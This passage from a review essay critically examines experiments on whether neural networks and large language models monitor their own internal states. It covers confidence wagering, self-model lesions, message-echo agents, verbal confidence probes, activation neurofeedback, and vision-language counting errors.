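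A bet counted as good if it was high on a correct answer or low on a wrong one. The bets got worse over the first 40 passes, until they were no better than chance, and then improved. At the low point, the first network was right half the time. Cleeremans and colleagues suggest that the second network then shifted from a safe strategy of low bets to learning to tell right answers from wrong ones.

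But a network that ignored the hidden units and always bet on the more common outcome would produce a similar curve. When the first network is right 10% of the time, always betting low is correct 90% of the time. At 50% accuracy no fixed bet beats chance, and at 90% accuracy always betting high is correct 90% of the time. Such a network would have a Type-2 AUROC of only 0.5. Consistent with this, the researchers report mostly low bets early in training and high bets later. They also trained a "low awareness" version with a learning rate a million times smaller. Its betting error rose over the first 40 passes too, although it can hardly have learned anything.

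Even if the second network bet well on individual digits, it would be unclear what information it was using. There were only ten inputs, and at any point in training each produced one hidden pattern, so the second network could succeed by learning which digits the first one got wrong. In the version described in *Higher order thoughts in action* (Timmermans, Schilbach and colleagues, 2012), every unit of the first network feeds into the second, including the input units. The second network could then estimate how difficult an input is without using anything the first network did with it. A better test would present one digit repeatedly, disturb the first network's hidden units by different amounts, and check whether the bets change with the size of the disturbance.

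The training target is also an odd model of human confidence. Timmermans and colleagues point out that a person who says "guess" means they are unsure, not that they are wrong. A network trained to bet low on errors learns to predict errors, which is a somewhat different task from reporting uncertainty.

The same group has used this design to model blindsight. Because the wager has no effect on the first network's answer, anything that damages the second network or its training can easily leave good answers with uninformative bets. In the low-awareness version, the researchers produced this pattern themselves by setting the learning rate. The simulation shows that two connected networks could bet like the blindsight patient GY, but it is little evidence that his brain is arranged that way.

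Timmermans and colleagues deliberately place the second network outside the causal chain from stimulus to answer, so nothing else in the system uses the wager. If the wager counts as behaviour, the second network is a monitor used only for reporting, and it can't adjust how much weight the first network gives to its own signals.

### Removing a self-model

Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, built a monitor into an agent and then removed it. The agent moves around a small grid world, sees one of two cues, and later goes to one of two places to indicate which cue it saw. Noise makes the cue harder to detect on some trials than on others. The agent can bet after half of its answers. Confidence above 0.5 counts as a bet, which wins or loses one point, and lower confidence counts as opting out.

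The agent has a recurrent network, which carries 64 numbers from step to step, and a workspace of four slots with 16 numbers each. The workspace is modelled on global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many processes at once. A further module, the self-model, receives 89 numbers:

- the 64 numbers of the recurrent network
- a 16-number summary of the workspace
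- the raw scores of the seven possible actions
- two measures of uncertainty

It compresses these into a summary that varies along only about two independent dimensions. In this experiment, the policy, which chooses actions, took its input directly from the workspace, while the confidence output took its input only from the self-model.

Phua trained the agent to imitate a program that knew the right answers. A separate training signal taught the confidence output to predict whether the agent's next answer would be correct. Phua then replaced the self-model's output with zeros, without retraining, and compared each agent with its intact version. The figures are averages over 20 agents trained from different random starts.

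| | Intact | Self-model output set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 88.5% | 88.2% |
| Type-2 AUROC | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Confidence | Higher when accuracy was higher | About 0.54 on every trial |

Phua calls this a synthetic analogue of blindsight because the agent still performs the task, but its confidence is no longer related to its accuracy.

### How much of the lesion result the wiring fixes

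Most of this result follows from how the network is wired. If *z* is the self-model's output, confidence is some function *g*(*z*). Setting *z* to zero makes confidence *g*(0) on every trial, so the Type-2 AUROC is exactly 0.5 whatever the agent has learned. If *g* is a logistic function, a bias of 0.16 gives a confidence of 1/(1 + e^−0.16) = 0.54. The policy doesn't take *z* as input, so the lesion couldn't have harmed it, and the difference of 0.3 points is presumably sampling error.

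The wiring doesn't determine how good the intact agent's confidence is, but the score of 0.92 could have several sources. The cue was clearer on some trials than on others, so the self-model could have tracked the cue's clarity, much like the network whose confidence depended only on blur. It could also have passed on how close the action scores were, since it receives them directly. In that case it would be reading the agent's own state, though more its decision than its perception. Testing agents on cues that are all equally clear would help separate these possibilities.

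The result of another of Phua's lesions depends less on how the confidence output is wired. This lesion removed the workspace but left the self-model intact, still receiving the recurrent state and the action scores. The Type-2 AUROC was 0.492, close to chance. However, the policy also reads the workspace, so the lesion presumably left the agent guessing, which would bring the score down to chance anyway. The betting is more informative, because a monitor that detected the loss of the workspace should have made the agents opt out almost always. They opted out only 13.6% of the time, compared with 4.4% when the workspace was intact.

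The betting also weakens the comparison with blindsight. Without its self-model, the agent has a constant confidence of 0.54, whether or not its answer is right. This is just above the threshold, so the agent would bet every time and, at 88.2% accuracy, earn an average of 0.882 − 0.118 = 0.76 points per bet. GY, by contrast, often bet low when he was right.

The rest of the agent does not seem to need the self-model either. Phua added noise to the workspace and found that agents with a self-model tolerated far more of it than agents with only a workspace. But the agents with a self-model remained robust when it was turned off and the policy read the workspace directly. Training with a self-model may therefore make the workspace more robust, but there is no sign that the agent uses the self-model to filter noise while it acts.

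A lesion would be more informative if the confidence output received input from the whole agent. Researchers could then test whether training had concentrated the information about reliability in one part, and whether the agent could still do the task without it. Phua also leaves open whether useful confidence could develop from reward alone, without labels marking answers as correct or incorrect.

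### Agents that receive an echo of their messages

In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (2026) trained pairs of recurrent networks to coordinate by exchanging messages, without a built-in self-model or labels of this kind. They then looked for signs that each agent was checking its own messages.

Each agent has a private state of 0, 1 or 2 and a context number from 0 to 5. At each of ten steps it has to choose one action that depends on its own state and another that depends on its partner's. The correct action for the partner's state is

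*a* = (*s*_partner + *c*_own + *t*) mod 3,

where *c* is the context, *t* is the step and "mod 3" means the remainder after division by 3. If the partner's state is 2, the agent's context is 4 and the step is 3, the sum is 9 and the correct action is 0.

Each agent sees its own state only at the first step, so it has to remember that state, and it never sees its partner's. At every step, each agent sends one of seven tokens, one of which is silence. Sending any of the other six incurs a small penalty. The two agents share the reward for correct actions, and training does not assign meanings to the tokens. Communication raised accuracy on the partner's state from 33% (chance) to 91%. Every pair developed a different code.

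In the main condition, each agent also receives an echo of its own previous message. On a quarter of steps, the channel replaces the message with a random token, and the echo contains the replacement. An agent could therefore detect that its partner had received the wrong message by comparing the echo with the message it had chosen.

On average over ten trained pairs, the agents' probability of speaking at the next step was 0.118 higher after a corrupted echo than after a clean one. The effect was positive in all ten pairs, though it was only 0.014 in the weakest. The partner, which had received the corrupted message, showed almost no change (0.001).

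The increase depended on the echo. It remained at 0.117 when Wu and Xiao silenced the partner's messages, and disappeared when they silenced the echo instead. Pairs trained without an echo communicated almost as well but didn't develop the response (−0.002).

### What the agents respond to

In a pair trained without an echo, the echo slot always contains silence, so the agents never have a changing input there to learn from. Comparing them with the main condition therefore can't show that the content of the echo matters, so Wu and Xiao trained two further groups.

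In the yoked condition, the slot contained the agent's own token from the same step of a different episode. These tokens had the same overall statistics as a real echo but no connection to the current exchange. In the broadcast condition, each agent received both agents' last tokens in two unlabelled slots whose order changed at random, so neither slot was marked as its own.

Wu and Xiao compared all four conditions by forcing a mismatch at step 2 and calculating each agent's exact probability of speaking next. These probabilities can be compared with one another, but not with the 0.118 above, which comes from a different procedure.

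| Feedback during training | Trained pairs | Change in speaking when the agent's own token was altered | Change when the partner's token was altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo in its own slot | 10 | +0.231 | −0.001 |
| No echo | 10 | 0.000 | −0.003 |
| Own token from another episode (yoked) | 10 | 0.000 | +0.001 |
| Both tokens in unlabelled slots (broadcast) | 5 | +0.235 | +0.070 |

The yoked agents, whose feedback line came from another episode, had a response of about 0.000002, so agents do not respond to every input line that carries tokens. But the yoked line carried no useful information about the current episode, so training did not reward using it. Altering it changed the agents' hidden state only 2.8% as much as altering the partner's message did, so they mostly ignored it. The control shows that the feedback has to be informative, but not that the agent treats it as feedback about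 itself.

The broadcast result is stronger evidence for that, because these agents had to work out which token was their own. They responded much more to a change in their own token than to a change in their partner's. Wu and Xiao acknowledge two ways an agent could have told the tokens apart. It could match each token against its memory of what it had just sent, or it could recognise its own code, since the two agents are separate networks that may use tokens differently. Recognising a code needs no memory of the particular message.

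The extra messages do help. After a forced mismatch at step 2, delivering the agent's next message raised the partner's accuracy by 7.9 percentage points compared with substituting the same agent's token from another episode. The size of the response also followed the value of a correction:

| Step of the forced mismatch | Increase in speaking | Gain in partner's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.360 | 0.250 |
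| 2 | 0.162 | 0.079 |
| 3 | 0.026 | 0.011 |

By step 3 the partner usually has a good estimate of the agent's state, so the drawbacks of speaking outweigh its benefit. But part of the gain occurs even without an echo. In a noisy channel, the corresponding gain at step 2 was 0.111 for agents trained with an echo and 0.058 for those trained without one.

The agents' messages after a mismatch fit the idea of repair less well. An agent that had noticed a corrupted message would presumably repeat the original, but when agents spoke after Wu and Xiao had overridden their message, they sent the original token only 5% of the time and the wrong token that the echo had returned 39% of the time. Either would happen 14% of the time by chance. Wu and Xiao suggest that the mismatch determines whether an agent speaks and the echo determines what it says. Some tokens may mean the same thing, since there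 are six besides silence and only three states, but this doesn't explain why an agent would favour the wrong one.

The result was different in a variant where an agent's state could change partway through. A change of state raised the probability of speaking by 0.523 even without a mismatch. When there was also a mismatch, the agent almost always sent the token it would have sent without one, and almost never the token the echo had returned. Only about a fifth of the cases, from four of the five pairs, allowed this comparison. Wu and Xiao add that this result is expected if an agent's message depends almost entirely on its state and hardly at all on the echo. The variant therefore shows that messages stay up to date, but gives less evidence about how agents repair an error.

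### What timing explains in the decoding results

Wu and Xiao also probed the hidden state. A probe for whether the previous step's message had been corrupted was 92.8% accurate on average. A probe for whether the current step's message would be corrupted was 70.0% accurate, which is worse than the 75% achieved by always answering "not corrupted".

The second probe couldn't have succeeded, because the agent computes its hidden state before the channel corrupts the message. Its failure is a check that no information leaked into the analysis, but it is not evidence about how the agent works. The 92.8% result shows that once the echo has arrived, the hidden state contains information about whether it matched.

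Another pair of probes decoded the token an agent had chosen with an accuracy of 1.000 and the token actually sent with an accuracy of 0.747. Wu and Xiao take this gap as confirmation that the agent compares the echo with what it "meant" to say. But timing alone could produce the gap. If both probes read the hidden state that produced the message, the chosen token should be easy to decode because it depends directly on that state. The corruption hasn't happened yet, so the best guess about the sent token is the chosen one. This guess is right 75% of the time, or 1 − 0.25 × 6/7 = 79% of the time if the random replacement can be the original token.

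Whether this objection succeeds depends on which step the probes target. The main text doesn't specify the step, but according to an appendix, both probes decode the token from the previous step. By then the echo has arrived, so the order of events can't explain the gap. In that case, the perfect score shows that the agent retains either the token it chose or the state from which it can be worked out.

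This is still weak evidence of a comparison. A probe that ignored the echo and always guessed the chosen token would also score about 0.747. Wu and Xiao also say that agents trained without an echo encode their chosen messages in the ordinary way. An agent needs to remember its message to check it, but a memory of the message doesn't show that the agent checks it.

The researchers tried to determine what the agent compares by intervening at step 2. In one condition they made the agent send a different token, which the echo then returned. In the other they left the message unchanged and corrupted only the echo. Speaking increased by 0.141 in both. They conclude that the agent compares the echo with its intention and not with what was actually sent. But the agent's only information about what was sent comes from the echo, so it could not have compared the two. At the next step it receives the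 same kind of input in both conditions, so it would respond the same way whatever it compared.

Other results are better evidence that the hidden state encodes a mismatch. In all ten pairs, the response was also present when both agents had just spoken, so it cannot be explained only by an agent noticing a token in the echo after it had been silent. Wu and Xiao also tested whether agents were just recognising tokens they never use, by drawing the replacement tokens from the agent's own message probabilities and excluding the token it had chosen. A corruption probe trained on random replacements reached 87.1% on these, compared with 91.0% on random replacements and 65.8% with shuffled labels. It reached only 77.3% when the replacement was silence, but agents are often silent anyway, so many of those replacements may have changed nothing.

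Even so, this doesn't establish that the network has a state encoding "my message was corrupted" in addition to the states that encode the tokens. Wu and Xiao removed the directions that a token probe had used and fitted new probes to the rest. The new probes could still decode corruption, with a balanced accuracy of 0.892 (chance is 0.5), but they could also decode the token, at 0.432 (chance is 0.143). When Wu and Xiao removed about 120 of the 128 dimensions, the corruption probe's accuracy fell almost to chance, while some information about the token remained. They conclude that the two kinds of information are substantially entangled, and they don't claim that corruption is represented independently. Removing directions by projection has the same limit in larger networks.

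It is still hard to explain why a probe could also decode corruption late in the episode in agents trained without an echo, with an accuracy of 0.91 at step 6 and 0.96 at step 9. Wu and Xiao attribute this to indirect inference over several steps. But a corrupted message reaches the partner one step later, and the partner's reply takes another step to come back, so the agent has received no evidence of the corruption when the probe reads its state. A separately trained probe for the same property averaged only 0.699 on these agents. Until someone explains the late scores, the behavioural results are a safer guide to what the echo does.

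### The thermostat objection

Wu and Xiao use a thermometer to distinguish monitoring from simple sensitivity. It responds to temperature but can't detect and correct a wrong reading. They recognise that a thermostat is a harder case, because it compares a reading with a target and acts on the difference, yet nobody thinks it monitors itself.

They answer that a person chooses a thermostat's setting and an engineer decides how the device uses it, whereas the agent's target is the message that its own policy produced. The policy was learned without anyone specifying what the tokens mean. Each pair developed a different code, which supports this part of the argument.

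This is a good reply to the objection that the designers built in the answer. It is less convincing as an account of self-monitoring, because where a target came from doesn't determine what a system monitors. A thermostat that learned its setting from experience would still measure the air temperature in a room. The more relevant difference is that the agent's target represents something, which a thermostat's setting need not do. The chip's temperature sensor was ruled out on the same grounds.

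The agent also monitors its output, not its perception. It can use a mismatch to detect that the wrong message went out, much as speakers notice a slip when they hear their own voice, but not to detect that its representation of its own state is weak, unreliable or false. To test for a monitor of that representation, an experimenter could overwrite the agent's memory of its state and leave the message and the echo intact. If the agent only compares the echo with what it now remembers, it should speak as though the message had been corrupted. A monitor of the memory would have to respond differently to a corrupted memory than to a corrupted message.

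### Networks trained to model themselves

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory holds that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention and uses it to control where attention goes. Andrew Wilterson and Graziano tested this idea in 2021 with an agent that had to move a spotlight of attention to track and catch a ball. The agent learned the task when it had a representation of where its attention was. Disabling that representation after training greatly reduced the agent's performance, and agents that never had it learned poorly.

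The agent's behaviour depended on information about its own processing, something neither the two-network models nor Phua's lesion showed. But the researchers supplied the representation, so the experiment shows that such information is useful but doesn't establish that a network will form it on its own. The representation also concerns where attention is directed, which need not indicate how reliable the resulting perception is.

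Premakumar and colleagues gave networks the additional task of predicting their own internal states. According to Wu and Xiao, these networks became simpler and more predictable. That may be useful, but it complicates any claim that the network has learned to monitor itself, because a network can reduce its prediction error either by modelling its states better or by making them easier to predict. In the extreme case, a network whose hidden state never changed would predict that state perfectly, even though there would be no changes to monitor.

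## Is a large model's confidence a reading of its own state?

Large language models can rate their own confidence when asked, so researchers can look for a monitor in them without having to build one. But at least three processes could produce the rating. Suppose a model says the capital of Australia is "Canberra" and rates its confidence at 90%. The rating could restate how probable "Canberra" was as the next word. It could estimate how hard the question is, which the model could do without answering it. Or it could assess the internal state that produced the answer, such as how strongly the model recalled the fact, and only this third process involves a monitoring representation.

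The three processes predict different ratings when an experimenter keeps the question fixed and weakens the state behind the answer.

| What the rating reflects | If the answer becomes less probable | If the answer stays equally probable |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the answer | Falls | Stays the same |
| Difficulty of the question | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| State that produced the answer | Falls | Falls |

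The predictions for difficulty hold only if the intervention does not change the model's estimate of difficulty. Overwriting everything at one token position may replace that estimate too.

### Current noise and expected noise

A monitor may itself use information about difficulty. In the Bayesian account of Peters and Azimi Asrari, the brain combines a momentary estimate of the noise in a first-order representation with what it has learned to expect:

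p(*u* | *e*) ∝ p(*e* | *u*) p(*u*).

Here *u* is the uncertainty in the first-order representation and *e* is the momentary estimate of that uncertainty. The term p(*u*) is the learned expectation, and p(*e* | *u*) is the probability of getting this estimate at a given level of uncertainty. Confidence reports reflect the combined result on the left.

Suppose a cat signal is either clean or noisy, and the momentary estimate is "clean" for 80% of clean signals and 40% of noisy ones. In daylight, 90% of signals are clean. When the estimate is "clean", the probability that the signal really is clean is

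(0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.95.

In fog, only 20% of signals are clean, and the same estimate should give

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.33.

A monitor that keeps using its daylight expectation in fog will still give 95% confidence. Its momentary estimates are no worse than before, but its expectation is wrong. Winter and Peters found in 2022 that a similar error could explain why people's confidence in central and peripheral vision doesn't match their accuracy.

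An experimenter can test the momentary estimate by varying the signal's noise under fixed conditions, and the expectation by varying the conditions at a fixed noise level. Existing brain studies mostly measure only the combined result. Researchers can decode uncertainty about a grating's tilt from activity in the visual cortex, and people's choices vary more when this uncertainty is higher. But as Peters and Azimi Asrari point out, this shows only that the uncertainty affects decisions. A noisy signal would make choices more variable even if nothing in the brain represented its noise.

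### Where language models form their confidence

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) reported that models' answer probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. Before answering a question, models could also predict whether they would get it right. The paper calls this prediction P(IK), the probability that "I know". P(IK) can't restate the strength of an answer the model hasn't given, but it could be an estimate of the question's difficulty.

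More recent work examines verbal confidence, which a model states in words or as a number. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model computes its confidence when asked or has already stored it. They gave Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, trivia questions with its own earlier answers and asked it to rate its confidence in them. In a transformer like Gemma, each token position receives information only from earlier positions, so at the line break after the answer, the model has no information that a request for a rating will follow.

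Adding a high- or low-confidence direction at the line break changed the rating, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. At the last token before the rating, the effect peaked at layers 30 to 35. The same intervention one token after the line break had no effect. The earlier peak at the line break suggests that confidence forms there and then moves to the position where the model states it.

The researchers also blocked attention, the mechanism by which one position takes information from another. With a short prompt, blocking the last token's attention to the line break changed about 21% of ratings. Blocking its attention to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did. With a longer prompt, blocking attention to the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information reached the last token by another route.

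Kumaran and colleagues then changed the stored state while keeping the question and answer in place. They took the line-break activations from a question with a low confidence rating and inserted them into a run with a high one. The rating fell, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar ratings controlled for general disruption. The answer was fixed in the prompt, so confidence can change even when the answer doesn't.

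The swap doesn't rule out that the model's ratings are estimates of question difficulty. Questions with low ratings are probably harder, so the inserted activations may have carried information about difficulty from one run to the other. A better control would take both sets of activations from runs on the same question, with the recalled fact weakened in one run.

### Confidence beyond answer probability

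The verbal confidence rating reflects more than the answer's probability. Kumaran and colleagues found that six measures based on the probabilities of the answer tokens together explained 10% of the variance in the rating, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Steering, patching and ablation at the token just before the answer, where the model computes the answer's first token, had no effect on the rating.

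They take this null result as support for the view that the model evaluates its answer separately. It is also evidence against a monitor of the state that produced the answer, since changing part of that state didn't change confidence. The evidence is limited because the model may recall the fact earlier, while it processes the question, and a monitor could track its activity at that stage.

Models may detect their own errors through an evaluation separate from the probability they assign to an answer. If a model always gives its most probable answer, that probability alone can't show that another answer would have been better. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma its own answers and asked whether they were correct. Gemma accepted 98% of the correct answers and 68% of the wrong ones. Answer probability did not help predict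 which wrong answers it would reject (AUROC 0.48). Verbal confidence was a better predictor (0.74), and a probe at the line break was the best (at least 0.89).

The probe's success in these figures isn't surprising, because they concern the model's verdict, which later layers may compute partly from the line-break activations. Predicting which revisions will succeed is a harder test. When Gemma changed a wrong answer, the probe predicted whether the new answer would be correct (AUROC 0.61) better than a combination of the model's outputs did (0.48). That difference is small, but it was larger for Qwen 2.5 7B (0.77 and 0.57).

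To control for difficulty, the researchers added an estimate of P(IK) for each question, and the line-break probe still improved the predictions. This is useful evidence, but P(IK) is an imperfect estimate, so some effect of difficulty may remain. They also report that the error-detection and P(IK) probes have nearly orthogonal directions (cosine similarity 0.007), and conclude that the error signal is not a proxy for difficulty. Orthogonality alone can't support that conclusion, because two orthogonal probes can use different parts of the same signal, as the two cat probes did in the projection example.

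Even with the influence of difficulty removed, the signal may not be about the model's own state. Kumaran and colleagues compare it to recognition, as when someone can't recall a name but knows that a suggested one is wrong. Checking whether an answer fits a question is a judgment about the world, and a model can make it about anyone's answer. Gemma could also judge wrong answers it hadn't given, which the researchers substituted for its own. Its d′, a measure of how well it told right answers from wrong ones, was 1.67 on its own answers, 2.57 with plausible substitutes and 5.08 with unrelated ones.

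A fourth explanation of the rating is therefore that the model checks its answer afresh. To test this, an experimenter could weaken the model's recall while it produces an answer, leave the later check intact, and keep only the runs in which the answer doesn't change. Confidence should fall if the model monitors its recall, but not if it checks the answer afresh.

### What steering changes

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) compares a model's stated confidence with its chance of being right. Miao and Ungar trained one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts and another to predict its stated confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe explained 55% of the variance on new questions and the second explained 85%, but the cosine similarity between their directions was below 0.04. They conclude that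 the model encodes its chance of being right but doesn't use it when stating its confidence.

A success rate over 50 attempts also measures how difficult the question is for that model. Miao and Ungar used activations from the end of the prompt, which are the same for every attempt at a question, so their probe can't tell a successful attempt from a failed one. Looking for self-monitoring would require recording activations after each answer and comparing right and wrong attempts at the same question.

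Their steering direction does control for difficulty, because it compares runs of the same question. They gave the model each question under 11 prompts that asked for different levels of confidence, then subtracted its activations on low-confidence runs from those on high-confidence runs. Adding this direction to Mistral-7B raised its average confidence on maths problems from 65% to 99%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 23%. However, because the prompts specified how confident to be, the direction may encode an instruction to sound sure. In these steering tests, the model also only had to state its confidence. When it had to solve the problem too, stronger steering reduced its accuracy, so the intervention didn't change confidence alone.

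In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether confidence affects what a model does. They recorded the probability GPT-4o gave to its chosen option on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then repeated the questions with an option to abstain. Lower probabilities predicted more abstentions. To measure difficulty, they ran each question 20 times with the options in different orders and counted how often GPT-4o was right. Once they included confidence in the analysis, difficulty had only a marginal effect on abstention (p = 0.053).

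This control removes a question's average difficulty, but the order of the options is part of the input and could make one version harder than another. Verbal confidence also predicted abstention independently of answer probability in all four models tested, although it was worse than answer probability at separating right from wrong answers. A model's decision to abstain therefore doesn't depend only on the probability of its answer.

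Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time when steered towards low confidence and 7.0% when steered towards high confidence. This shows that steering affects behaviour, but not that it changes confidence separately from the answer. The researchers found the steering direction by comparing runs in which the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with runs in which the preference was weak, so adding it may simply push the model towards answering. They attribute about two-thirds of the effect to a shift in probability between the answers and the option to abstain.

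### Learning to report an activation

Confidence experiments start with a model's report of its confidence and look for the state behind it. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) instead chose the state first and tested whether a model could learn to report it. Their method adapts the neurofeedback that Cortese and colleagues used to shift people's confidence.

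Researchers showed a model sentences about moral and immoral behaviour, each labelled 0 or 1. To assign the labels, they averaged the model's activations over each sentence, projected the average onto a chosen direction and split the results into two groups. After up to several hundred examples, the model had to label a new sentence, write a sentence that would produce a given label, or shift its activations towards a label while processing a sentence it hadn't chosen.

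One direction separated moral from immoral sentences, and the others were principal components, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Llama 3.1 8B reported the morality direction best and learned it from relatively few examples. It did reasonably well on the components with the most variance and worse on those with less. In every case it fell well short of an ideal observer with access to the activations.

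The model's ability to shift its activations followed a similar pattern. When it wrote its own sentence, it could shift the morality direction strongly and component 2 moderately, but component 512 only slightly. The effects were much smaller when it couldn't choose the sentence, and close to zero in early layers. Examples based on other directions often shifted a high-variance component more than examples based on that component did, so the control wasn't very specific.

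Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor a small part of their internal activity. But the text of a sentence largely determines the activations it produces, so a model could learn which sentences receive a 1 without monitoring its activations. This would also explain why the model did best with morality, which is easy to infer from the examples.

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, and they keep the models from choosing their words by having them repeat one sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the models received a score based on their activations. The score rewarded positive sentiment in one condition and negative sentiment in another, and it was random in a third. With neutral sentences, the probe's sentiment reading rose in all three conditions. Some comparisons across the four models and three datasets were statistically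 significant, but the effects were small and inconsistent.

*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) tested the objection by having models write sentences to move either their own scores or another model's. Most of the 42 scores were hard to infer from the text. On a 100-point scale, Gemma-4-31B moved its own scores by an average of 24 points in the instructed direction, and Qwen3.5-27B moved its own by 11. Both moved other models' scores by similar amounts, so their success didn't require access to their own activations.

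When the sentence was fixed, seven of ten models showed no control over the score. In the other three, instructions to raise and lower the score produced a difference of up to 2 points, after correcting for sessions with random scores. Word choice can't explain this difference, so some models can apparently adjust how they process a sentence. But the score comes from the experimenter, and a model could respond to it without representing its own activations. Baldelli and colleagues don't claim that this control is introspection.

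The reporting task needs a control in which the sentence stays fixed but the model's activations change. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) does this by altering a model's internal belief states, and presents the link between those states and the model's reports as preliminary evidence of monitoring. However, changing a belief may also change how the model interprets the sentence, and ordinary classification would then produce a different label without any monitoring. A better control would change the activations along a direction unrelated to the sentence's meaning.

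### Failure prediction in vision

For image classifiers, confidence usually means the highest softmax probability. Chuan Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that modern classifiers are often overconfident, and that dividing the raw scores by a constant before the softmax can correct much of this. With raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, dividing by 2 lowers the highest probability from 0.67 to 0.51 without changing which class ranks first. Because the correction uses no new information about the network's state, better calibration is not evidence of self-monitoring.

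Engineers can also train a separate system to predict a vision system's failures. In *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems* (2014), Peng Zhang and colleagues did this from the input image alone, so their predictor estimated how difficult the image was. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019), Charles Corbière and colleagues instead trained a second network on a classifier's internal features to estimate the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. That probability is unknown in ordinary use because the correct class is unknown. This estimate predicted errors better than the classifier's highest softmax probability did.

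Like the driving monitor of Yatbaz and colleagues, such a predictor may only be responding to properties of the image, such as clutter. Comparing it with the best predictor trained on images alone would show whether the internal features help. Weakening those features while keeping the image fixed would test whether the prediction follows the network's state. Even if the predictor passed both tests, the system would be monitoring itself only if it used the prediction.

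*From internal models toward metacognitive AI* (Kawato and Cortese, 2021) proposes a system that would use such a signal. At each level of a visual hierarchy, a bottom-up model infers a representation *x* from the level below, and a top-down model generates its own version, *x̂*. The system computes the mismatch ‖*x̂* − *x*‖ and gives more influence to pairs of models with smaller mismatches. If *x* is (3, 1) and *x̂* is (3, 4), the mismatch is 3.

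Here the comparison takes place inside the system and affects later processing. But the proposal is a theory of the brain and a plan for future AI, and it includes no results from a trained vision network. An unfamiliar image could also increase the mismatch, because neither model has learned to handle it. To test whether the signal tracks more than the image's difficulty, an experimenter would have to disturb one of the models while keeping the image the same.

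## Do vision-language models report what their earlier layers encode?

Vision-language models are easier to test than models answering trivia questions, because an experimenter can edit the image, keep the question the same, and follow the effect of the edit through the layers to the answer. With trivia questions, it is hard to change what a model recalls without also changing the question.

### How an image enters a language model

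Vision-language models normally have three parts. A vision encoder divides the image into patches and computes a vector for each. A projection converts those vectors into the format of the language model's word vectors. The language model then processes them like tokens, usually before the question. Attention lets later positions take information from the image positions, and the model computes the first word of its answer at the last position of the prompt.

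Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, found that probes for the contents of a diagram were about as accurate at the start of the language model as at the end of the encoder, so the projection between them loses little of what those probes can decode. Dai and colleagues patched activations from solved card puzzles into failed ones. At the first block of a small Qwen model, patching the image positions from the matching puzzle corrected 96 percentage points more failures than patching them from an unrelated one, while patching the text positions gave no such advantage. At block 24, the advantage was 37 points for image positions and 36 for text positions, which suggests that information from the image had spread to the text positions by then.

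An experimenter can decode what the model encodes about an image at one layer and compare it with what later layers encode and with the model's answer. The comparison is most informative when the image contradicts what the model learned in training, because the answer then shows whether the model followed the image or its training.

### Counting in altered images

Zhou and colleagues created this conflict with edited pictures such as the three-legged ostrich. The smaller Qwen model they tested, with 3 billion parameters, counted correctly in 138 of 197 original pictures but in only 6 of the edited versions. For 131 of those 138 pictures, it repeated the original count after the edit.

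When Qwen gave the familiar count instead of the real count, a probe at some intermediate layer had given the real count a probability above 50% in 49.8% of cases for the 3B model and 62.5% for the 7B model. It is uncertain how accurate the probes are on unusual images, and these percentages also lack a baseline. The same probes might sometimes give "three" a probability above 50% for the unedited ostrich with two legs, and only the excess over that rate would be due to the edit.

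The paired-image test avoids this problem because it measures how much the edit changes the decoded count. In the 3B model, that change barely predicted the output until the late layers, and swapping the state at the last position had little effect until layer 27. This layer applies attention, then processes each position separately. Swapping the state just before attention shifted the output toward the real count by 0.067, while swapping it just after attention shifted the output by 0.227, so almost all of the jump comes from attention.

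A swap before attention carries over everything the last position already encodes about the edited image, including the count that the probes decode there. Yet it produced less than a quarter of the edit's total effect on the output. About half of the total effect came from information that attention in layer 27 moved from other positions. The count in the middle layers may therefore be a by-product that the model hardly uses, rather than a correct signal that a prior overrode.

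The edit affected the output, but only slightly. Zhou and colleagues found that it raised the model's raw score for the real count, relative to its score for the familiar count, by an average of 0.30. This multiplies the odds of the real count against the familiar one by about 1.35 (e^0.30). Odds of 1 to 20 would become about 1 to 15, and the model would still give the familiar answer.

Fine-tuning the language model on such pairs raised accuracy on a set of these images from 11.6% to 65.2%. This suggests that the encoder already supplied enough information to count, although the model may have partly memorised the pictures. The researchers ran the swaps only on the 3B model. They found the same correlational pattern in Qwen 7B and a LLaVA model, where a lasting link to the output began 59% and 77% of the way through the layers, respectively.

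### What a monitor would have to register

When a prior overrides an image signal, one first-order estimate outweighs another, and the network does not have to keep a record of this. A monitor would be an additional state that encodes something about the event, for example that the image signal and the answer disagree, or that the answer came from a prior about what ostriches usually look like.

Such a state should differ between runs where the image determines the answer and runs where the prior does, even if the image and question are the same. The network should also use it, perhaps by lowering its confidence or taking more information from the image. Decoding alone can't establish this, because if traces of both counts remain in the residual stream, a probe with a hidden layer could compare them and predict an override that no part of the network registers.

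### Findings missing from the answer

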